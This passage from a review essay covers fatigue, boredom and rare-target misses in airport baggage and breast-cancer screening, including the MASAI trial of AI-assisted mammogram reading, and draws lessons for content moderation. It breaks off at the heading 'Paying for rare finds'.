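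## Studies of fatigue, boredom and long shifts

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two at most, but moderators do this work all day. Psychologists have studied long watches since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. They call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

### Mackworth's clock test

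In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which Royal Air Force observers watched a pointer move around a plain dial, one step per second. About once in a hundred movements, the pointer jumped two steps, which the observers had to report. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Similar limits still apply to airport screeners and to people who check cervical smears, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024).

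Later experiments found that detection falls most when items arrive quickly or when people must compare each item with a standard they hold in memory. Moderators often work under both conditions, since many have a quota and judge posts against a policy they have learned.

Psychologists disagree about why people detect fewer targets the longer they work. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes the rival theories. According to resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which would explain why detection falls faster when there are more items per minute. According to underload theory, monotony lets attention drift, so people miss targets. A newer theory, proposed by Rubinstein in 2020 for inspection work, is that people save effort by deciding faster and becoming more willing to answer that no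 target is present.

False alarms help separate these explanations. If reviewers miss more because they are exhausted or distracted, their false alarms should not fall. If they are saving effort by adopting a stricter criterion for flagging items, false alarms should fall too. Results from baggage screening mostly fit the stricter criterion. In a four-hour laboratory test of professional screeners, hits, false alarms and decision times were all lower after the first hour. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners work for an hour with or without breaks. False alarms fell after the first 20 minutes and decisions kept getting faster. Screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

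### Mind wandering and rare targets

Boredom might also contribute to the low-prevalence effect, because a long run of harmless items gives people little to hold their attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested this with 60 people who each completed 1,420 online searches for a coloured T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After one in four searches, the software asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the task or about something else. The researchers gave no feedback, so that participants would not blame a wandering mind whenever they learned of a mistake.

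People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and more when targets were rare. The researchers compared statistical models that predicted accuracy from mind wandering, prevalence or both. The best model for misses used mind wandering alone, and models without it did far worse. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect and that prevalence also has some direct effect. They consider it too extreme to conclude from the best model that prevalence has no effect, because that model was only slightly better than the next best and two decades of research contradict that conclusion.

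People's false alarms and response times suggest that mind wandering may explain less than this. People missed more targets both when their minds wandered and when targets were rare. But mind wandering came with more false alarms and slower "absent" answers, while rare targets came with fewer false alarms and faster "absent" answers. In signal detection terms, mind wandering seems to lower sensitivity, while low prevalence mainly makes the criterion stricter. So mind wandering could cause some of the extra misses when targets are rare, but it can't explain the drop in false alarms or the faster answers. Caruso and colleagues also found that sensitivity stayed nearly constant, which makes a large effect of mind wandering unlikely.

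Self-reports are another weakness. People said whether their minds had wandered only after they had answered, so someone who sensed a mistake might have assumed that they hadn't been concentrating. Withholding feedback may not prevent this, since Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers slowed down after misses that nobody had pointed out. Low prevalence was associated with more mind wandering in searches that contained a target, but not clearly in searches without one. Targets appeared at random, so people could not have been more distracted before the searches that had one. The difference between the two kinds of search may be due to chance, or people's reports may partly reflect how the search went. Dewis and colleagues also suspect a bias in the other direction, because asking people about mind wandering so often may have kept their minds on the task.

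Dewis and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else influences both mind wandering and accuracy. They assigned prevalence at random but only measured mind wandering. A tired or unmotivated person might both daydream more and search less carefully. A better test would change how much people's minds wander while keeping prevalence the same. If less mind wandering led to fewer misses, platforms might be able to help moderators by varying their work, without making violations more common in the queue.

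### Screeners and radiologists at work

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening of cabin bags to 20 minutes. Many airports use software that inserts pictures of forbidden items into the images of real bags and records how often screeners miss them. Meuter and Lacherez used such records in a 2016 study, which Buser and colleagues summarise. Detection stayed stable for up to 30 minutes when screeners had few images to inspect. When they handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of inserted items they missed rose from 6% to 8% after 20 minutes and to 13% after 30.

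In their own field study, Buser and colleagues let one group of screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes at a time while another group kept to the usual 20. Over four months, the 41 screeners inspected more than 436,000 images, about 2% of which contained an inserted item. In the 60-minute group, detection again fell over time only when the workload was high. Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. The researchers suggest that airports consider extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes.

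However, screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and the longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. Most of the data on the last part of the hour therefore come from people who felt able to continue. The study supports letting screeners choose when to stop, but is weaker evidence of what would happen if an employer required everyone to work for an hour. Unlike most moderators, the screeners also learned at once whether they had caught or missed an inserted item, which may have helped keep them alert.

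Breast screening provides a much larger test. In England, two people read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If readers became less vigilant towards the end of a batch, two who worked in the same order would both be least vigilant when reading the same women's mammograms, so reversing the order for one of them should catch more cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned batches to be read in the same order or in reverse order in a trial with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women.

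The two readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which rules out the 0.05-point gain the researchers had hoped for. The readers disagreed about equally often in both arrangements. In about two-thirds of the centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same in centres where the second reader could not see it.

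The trial has two limits as a test of fatigue. Reading a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers did not control or record breaks. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data by how many cases each reader had read since a break of at least 20 minutes. They also added cancers that doctors diagnosed within three years of screening, which let them estimate misses. As readers worked through up to 200 cases, they became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests:

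| Cases since the last break | Share of women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

Recalls fell as readers worked through a batch of mammograms. This happened whichever end of the batch they started from, so it was not because the more suspicious mammograms came first. The share of cancers they detected did not change significantly, even though reading 200 cases takes most readers more than two hours.

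Still, the result does not rule out a moderate decline in detection. The researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If that factor compounds over 200 cases, readers would find about 8% fewer cancers at the end than at the start, with an interval from about 21% fewer to 3% more.

A Norwegian study of 610,000 women did find a small, statistically significant decline. After 100 cases, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers than at the start of a session. The English estimate for 100 cases is a decline of about 4%, so the two results may be more alike than their headline findings. For every thousand women screened, the Norwegian radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers but also recalled ten fewer healthy women, which is 50 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed. That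 trade-off could be acceptable in cancer screening, where false alarms lead to anxiety and further tests, but it would be harder to accept for a platform looking for credible threats to life.

### Why professionals may decline less

In Mackworth's test, the pointer's jump lasted only an instant, so observers missed it if their attention lapsed for a second. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose mind wanders can look again. Readers also choose their own pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add that mammograms are more varied than a clock face and that readers may care more about finding cancer than volunteers in an experiment do about finding a target. Some psychologists go further and argue that laboratory conditions create the vigilance decrement.

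Another possible reason is that readers start with a lenient criterion. They recall about four women in a hundred, although fewer than one in a hundred has cancer. If they become stricter during a session, the women they stop recalling are mostly those with very faint signs, few of whom have cancer. The 2024 analysis supports this explanation, because the criterion became stricter over a session without a matching change in sensitivity (d′). Moderators who already require strong evidence to call something a violation would have less room to become stricter, and the same shift could make them miss more real violations.

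After a break, especially a long one, the English readers went back to recalling women more readily, and they raised more false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers work through long sessions without interruption if they wish. The English data show no clear gain in detection after a break, so if breaks affect moderators the same way, a platform that schedules frequent breaks to reduce misses might get only extra false alarms.

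Moderators' working conditions fall somewhere between those of airport screeners and radiologists. A post or image stays on the screen, as a mammogram does, but a violation in a video or live stream may pass in a moment. Moderators who handle 700 to 2,000 items in an eight-hour day spend 14 to 41 seconds on each. The slowest pace is close to the English readers' median of 36 seconds per case, and the fastest approaches the pace at which airport screeners began to miss more. Fatigue is therefore probably a greater danger where a quota sets the pace than where moderators can slow down for a difficult item.

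### Distress, quotas and turnover among moderators

Moderators also face a strain that most baggage screeners do not, because the material they review can be disturbing. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 11,000 moderators over inadequate mental health support. Journalists and researchers have documented many cases of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, but Das, Dang and Lease acknowledged in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020) that nobody knew how common post-traumatic stress disorder was among moderators. They also cite moderators who said that constant checks on their accuracy put as much pressure on them as a quota.

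In 2020, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 staff at a medium-sized chat platform, whose name they changed, for *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*. Established moderators had to handle 500 user reports a week, or about one every five minutes in a 40-hour week. They could opt out of kinds of content they found hard to view and ask colleagues for a second opinion. The staff valued this support but still found the work very taxing.

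Ten of the 19 had worked there for seven months or less, and only four for more than two years, so many were still gaining experience. Because the team was expanding quickly, these figures don't show how many people had left. High turnover would have a similar effect on any platform, because experienced moderators would take their knowledge of rare violations with them and their replacements might need months to encounter the same kinds of case.

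Neither the interviews nor the experiments by Das and colleagues tested whether moderators miss more violations as a shift goes on. Distress is a poor substitute for that measurement, because moderators may still recognise violent images reliably when upset by them, or let coded threats through out of boredom while feeling fine.

### Blurred and greyscale images

Some platforms let moderators blur images or remove the colour to make them less disturbing, but this may also make violations harder to recognise. Das and colleagues paid online workers to sort images into sexual, graphic and safe categories. A moderate blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points compared with clear images, and a strong one by 26.9 points. When workers could reveal parts of a strongly blurred image by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate as with clear images and took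 about as long.

Only 18% of the workers who used the mouse thought that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw clear images. But each worker judged only nine images, so they were guessing how a whole day would feel. In an earlier trial with Google's own moderators, blurring irritated them, although greyscale images improved their mood.

Experiments published in 2026 found no emotional benefit from blurring images or showing them in greyscale. Researchers randomly assigned 309 online workers to judge blurred, greyscale or unaltered images in a simulated moderation task. Anxiety and negative mood rose by similar amounts in all three groups, and unwanted memories of the images were about equally common. In a follow-up, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% preferred unaltered images, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately.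 Those who chose blurred or greyscale images fared no better emotionally, and they found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because people more sensitive to such images are more likely to choose these formats.

Accuracy hardly differed in these experiments. In the randomised one, the three groups recognised an average of 13.4 to 13.6 of 14 clear violations. But this was a weak test of whether blurring causes misses, because the researchers had adjusted the blur so that people could still identify the images, and they excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. Das and colleagues' tests of moderate and strong blurs are better evidence that obscuring an image can lower accuracy.

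Violations were also common in both sets of experiments. Two-thirds of the images that Das and colleagues used were sexual or graphic, so workers had good reason to look under the blur. Moderators who rarely find violations there might check fewer parts of an image, much as people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects. To find out, a platform would need to test blurring with a realistic share of violations over a full shift.

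Platforms could study fatigue with records they may already have. If they log the time of every decision, they can calculate how the share of items moderators call violations changes after each break, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did with recalls. Assigning items in random order would keep easy cases from collecting at one end of the shift. A fall in the share of items called violations would not prove that moderators were missing more violations, because they might only be raising fewer false alarms. To find out, the platform would need independent checks of items that moderators had passed early and late in the shift.

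## Field studies of airport and cancer screening

The fatigue studies followed screeners and radiologists at work, but they compared the start of a session with its end, and targets were equally rare at both points. To test whether rarity makes professionals miss more, researchers have to show them the same items at two prevalences. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this in a working breast-screening clinic for *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*.

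### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

The researchers chose mammograms from 100 women, 50 with cancer and 50 who had shown no sign of it for at least two years. Over nine months they added the mammograms to the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists at a large American hospital, under invented names and patient numbers. Each case went to one radiologist, and each radiologist saw about eight. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported spotting one before that. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

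The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible on the images. Leaving out the cases that a radiologist had read both times did not change the pattern, so memory does not explain it.

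The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for why radiologists missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real, since motivation should have the opposite effect. They also point out that the errors changed as they do in other search experiments, with more misses and somewhat fewer false alarms. A cleaner comparison was not feasible because radiologists would notice if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal cases.

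This answers the objection about motivation, but working conditions may also have differed. A radiologist in the clinic may face interruptions and a full list of patients, while the laboratory readers had set the time aside. The signal detection formulas give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, d′ would have stayed the same and false alarms in the clinic would have dropped to about 10%. With only 50 healthy cases, the gap between that figure and the observed 20% may be partly chance. Still, the rarity of cancer in the clinic probably explains much of the increase in misses, and working conditions may explain some of the rest.

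A radiologist had already passed some of the test mammograms as normal a year or two before the cancer was diagnosed, so the 30% is not the clinic's usual miss rate. The 30% figure is also imprecise, because 15 misses out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%. The difference between the two settings is more informative than either rate. If moderators behave similarly, a platform that tests them on a set where half the items are violations will underestimate how many they miss in a queue where violations are rare.

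Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect among newly trained US airport officers. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set but the fourth. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may account for part of the improvement, because the fourth set came late in the test. New officers also haven't spent years looking at harmless bags, so they may be less affected by rarity than experienced ones.

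### Undercover tests at airports

The most widely quoted failure rate for airport screening, 95%, is far higher. It comes from 2015 tests in which undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, as Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*. Researchers have since quoted it as a miss rate for baggage screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites it alongside the 30% from Evans's clinic as an example of what happens when targets are rare.

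The tests do not measure how well officers spot threats in X-ray images. In one of them, an investigator set off a metal detector, and officers then patted him down without finding the fake bomb taped to his back. In later Senate testimony about covert tests at eight airports, quoted in 50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*, Inspector General John Roth blamed technology and procedures as well as people.

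Seventy tests at dozens of airports also means only a few tests per airport, and fewer still for each way of hiding something. The overall failure rate is less uncertain than the small number of tests suggests, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 99%, but it applies only to the kinds of attack these investigators devised. John Pistole, then head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), told Congress in 2013 that the testers "know exactly what our protocols are" and can hide things better than the best terrorists. A Homeland Security spokesperson said, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, that the numbers in these reports never look good. Officials have an interest in playing down such results, but they are right that the testers were not typical passengers.

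In Meuter and Lacherez's airport records, screeners missed 6–13% of the fake threats in their X-ray images. They probably miss a larger share of real threats, because the fakes make targets more common and come with feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

The features that make the undercover tests a poor guide to ordinary screening make them more relevant to filter evasion, because people who evade filters can also study the published rules and learn from earlier removals. Reviewers may catch most ordinary violations and still miss nearly everything from such people. The 95% failure rate does not apply directly to content review, since it includes failed pat-downs and faulty machines. It could be too low for chatbots, because users can often try many versions of a request, while an investigator at a checkpoint usually gets one attempt.

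People can also get harmful content past reviewers by putting it in a form the reviewers aren't looking for. In an experiment described in Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to one scan, and only four radiologists reported it.

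Test results also depend on who runs the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team* describes a US Government Accountability Office report on the TSA's own covert tests, which found that officers caught many more forbidden items when local TSA staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did. Perhaps officers recognised their colleagues, or the colleagues chose easier disguises. *How Not to Red Team* argues that such tests should be independent, unannounced and similar to what a motivated adversary would try. A platform that lets its moderation team write its own evasion tests could easily get inflated results.

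### Cancers that surface between screenings

Most missed items are never discovered. As Wolfe notes, a patient with an overlooked cancer may leave the clinic and never return, and the researcher will not know that anyone made a mistake. Screening programmes partly solve this problem by waiting. If doctors diagnose a cancer after a clear screening and before the next one is due, they call it an interval cancer, and a programme can find these cases by checking its records against a cancer registry. It then calculates

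recall = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Doctors call this quantity sensitivity, which is different from d′. Sensitivity in Germany's breast cancer screening programme was about 70% between 2011 and 2016, even though two people read every mammogram, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Not all of the missing 30% were oversights, because some cancers grow quickly after a clear screening and others do not show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37, or 31%, and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

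Such re-examinations also involve judgment. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, used a middle category of "minimal signs" for images that were neither clearly normal nor clearly missed cancers. A radiologist who knows a woman later developed cancer will see more in her old mammogram. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed cancers ranging from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew the outcome. A moderation team that rereads an account's old messages after a violent attack has the same problem, because messages that looked like jokes at the time may now look like obvious threats.

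The measure also leaves out some misses. If a reader overlooks a slow-growing cancer and another reader finds it at the next screening, it never counts as an interval cancer.

Content moderation has no equivalent follow-up. No register records the harm done by missed posts, and most missed posts never lead to an event that someone could trace back to them. A second reviewer who relabels an approved post sees the same text as the first and may make the same mistake, whereas a biopsy result does not depend on how anyone read the mammogram.

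### AI that decides how many people read each scan

The main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, was interval cancers. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

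The radiologists saw the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on. They were also supposed to call back any woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

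| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. False alarms hardly changed, so the radiologists had not simply become more willing to call women back, as happened with the older computer aid.

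The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit but does not establish a decrease. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have made the women ill. The rise in recall from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from these additional cancers, so it probably overstates how many dangerous misses the AI prevented. More encouragingly, there were 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without it, although the researchers did not test that difference statistically.

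### Why the arrangement worked

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how unevenly the cancers were distributed among the AI's scores:

| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
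| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second reading therefore went to the 7% of women among whom radiologists found 85% of the cancers. Cancer was also much more common than usual in the cases those radiologists read, and they knew this from the score.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to demand less evidence of cancer when the risk was high and more when it was low. This would reduce misses in the first group and false alarms in the second. Signal detection theory supports this expectation. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is about 1.3 standard deviations lower when one woman in 14 has cancer than when one in 164 does.

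The experiments with computer aids found that showing reviewers an automated verdict can also make them miss what the machine has missed. MASAI does not rule this out for women with low scores, but the total number of interval cancers did not rise, so any such harm was probably small or offset by gains elsewhere. The radiologists also used their own judgment, calling back only 39% of the women in the top 1% of scores despite their instructions. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 they called back from this group had cancer.

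The trial cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the second reading, because the AI group received all three. It also used one AI system and one set of mostly experienced radiologists, who knew which trial group they were reading for. The increase in cancers found rose from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have trusted the AI more as they learned how their cases turned out. More trust could later become a weakness, and Lång warns of over-reliance in the safety analysis.

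Results from other countries also suggest that AI can help detect more cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand screenings with AI, and that the rate in a German study of 463,094 women was 5.7 without AI and 6.7 with it. Neither was a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the readers could explain part of the gains.

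### What changes when the target is trying to hide

In MASAI, unlike in most moderation systems, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, including the three-quarters with scores of 7 or below, so the AI never passed a scan by itself. Platforms handle far too much content for people to review all of it. On the trial's own figures, leaving the low-scoring scans unread would have missed only six of the 244 cancers found in the first 80,000 women and saved about two-thirds of the readings. A platform might reasonably accept missing a similar share of ordinary violations.

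Unlike tumours, people who post harmful content can change it to get a lower score. This moves harmful content into the low-scoring group, where a platform has the fewest reviewers and a reviewer may read thousands of items for each harmful one they find. A filter that concentrates reviewers on high-scoring items can therefore work very well on average and still give almost no protection against people who have learned how to score low.

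Even without deliberate disguise, the AI and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian data to compare the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one. The update therefore helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Many of the interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram to any reader or software.

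Finding such cancers may require a different examination. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is more sensitive than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone, according to *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026). In a trial published in December 2026, Swedish researchers used AI to pick out women who had received a clear mammogram but still seemed to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not, according to *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026).

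A platform could do something similar by using a second model to select from the conversations its filter had passed, and by giving investigators the user's full history instead of the same isolated message. Investigators would then see only the evasions that the second model rated as more suspicious than the first did.

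## Trials of ways to reduce misses

In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to help people miss fewer rare targets. The methods included having two people search, forcing slower answers, mixing common targets with rare ones, putting several targets in one display and adding periods when targets were common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only the periods of common targets, with feedback, raised detection of the rare ones.

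*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another partial success in the same experiments. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but showing a water bottle in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

### Bursts of common targets

In the successful experiment, people first practised on 300 simulated bags, half of which held a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. This search was interspersed with ten bursts of 40 bags, half with weapons, in which people learned after each bag whether they had been right. They missed no larger a share of weapons in the low-prevalence bags than in the bursts. False alarms rose and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had loosened people's criterion for reporting a weapon. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who get feedback only when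 targets are common estimate prevalence from those periods.

Bursts also worked on professionals. Cytologists, who examine cervical smears, and newly trained airport officers became more willing to report a target, and both groups' sensitivity improved. The officers' improvement lasted into the next set of bags, but other experiments suggest that the effect wears off within a few dozen displays, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

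In *When experience does not promote expertise*, researchers tested people on spotting fake identity documents and concluded that their data did not support feedback as a way to reduce misses. They added that nobody could give feedback at a real checkpoint, because anyone who already knew the right answer would not need a screener. Planted items avoid this problem because whoever planted them knows the answer.

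### Probe trials

A burst interrupts people's real work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested scattering the extra displays through the task instead. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a target. Some got a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, and others got 50 "probes", displays that always contained a target, at random points. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra displays, and the gains were similar. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and people searched about a quarter of a second longer before answering "absent".

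In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each letter. Detection of a letter improved more when it appeared in more of the probes. When all the probes contained one letter, detection of the other did not improve.

In a third experiment, with 32 students, probes raised detection from 68% to 76%, and eye tracking suggested why. Students looked first at objects that resembled the letter they had seen most often in probes, but they did not look at more objects before giving up. Misses in which they never looked at the target fell from 18% to 12.5% of target displays, while misses of targets they had looked at did not change significantly.

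Becker and his co-authors take this as a sign of better sensitivity, though they could not calculate d′ because false alarms were so rare. It is hard to rule out a looser criterion from the false alarms alone. If students had started with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a rise to 1.8% would explain the whole gain, which is one more false alarm per person. The eye movements are better evidence that something besides the criterion changed.

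A fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether the feedback mattered. Probes improved detection of the frequently probed letter with or without feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to people's impression that targets were common. They still recommend feedback, because people who miss a probe don't otherwise learn that it was there. Students who got no feedback missed about 30% of the probes.

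### Catch trials against a second reader

Planting targets takes up reviewers' time, which an employer could spend on a second reviewer instead. Chen and Howe compared these two uses in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, where students searched for simulated tumours that appeared in 4% of images. Under one protocol, two people judged every image and a third settled disagreements, as in the Australian state of Victoria. Under the other, one person judged each image and spent the time saved on "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The researchers told the students about the planted images, since a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

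The odds were about 9 to 1 that catch trials had raised detection when the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled the background, and more than 1,000 to 1 that they had raised false alarms. The false-alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity was no better than with two readers. In an easier version with letters, there was weak evidence that sensitivity improved, and students took longer before answering "absent". Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

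Only 13 students served as first readers with catch trials, so the estimates are rough. The experiment also had no condition in which one reader worked alone without catch trials, as happens in many content queues. It therefore shows that planting targets is a poor substitute for a second reader, but it does not show whether planting them helps a reader who works alone.

### Fake threats in real baggage

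Airports use software called threat image projection to insert stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The TSA's page *Threat Image Projection* lists the aims as keeping officers attentive, evaluating individual officers and shaping their training. At many European airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

The planted share is much smaller than in the laboratory, at least if the 2% in the field study by Buser and colleagues is typical:

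| Method | Planted images per 100 ordinary ones | Prevalence before | Prevalence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts (2007) | 40, half with a target | 2% | 16% |
| Probe trials, first experiment | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| Catch trials | 71 | 4% | 44% |
| Threat image projection | none added; 2 altered | near zero | about 2% |

It is unclear whether 2% is enough to change how screeners search. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at others, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt it early may differ in other ways, and American performance data are secret. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that airports' records of these data for 2009 to 2014 were incomplete and that the TSA had not analysed them nationally.

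The fake threats also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport, where screeners detected 88% of the fakes. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will score well on the fakes without getting better at finding real weapons.

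### Choosing the most suspicious item

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested a simpler remedy in three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. People had to pick the object most like the target in every display, whether or not a target was there, a method the researchers call "similarity search". With ordinary instructions, people missed many more targets when targets were rare. With similarity search, that difference disappeared.

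Requiring people to pick a suspicious object in every display removes the criterion, because they no longer have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. It also means they pick an object in every harmless display. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people said whether the object they had picked was really a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect came back at that step.

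A moderation team could adapt the idea by having one reviewer pick the worst post in each batch of 20 and send it to a second reviewer. This is an inference, but signal detection theory gives a rough forecast. If a batch contained one harmful post, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would pick it about 56% of the time. If 10,000 posts included 100 harmful ones scattered at random, the second reviewer would get 500 posts, about 53 of them harmful. Prevalence would rise from 1% to above 10%, but the first step would have missed nearly half of the harmful posts, more than the 30% that laboratory observers miss at 1% prevalence. The method looks worthwhile only where reviewers have become very reluctant to flag posts.

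### Paying for rare finds

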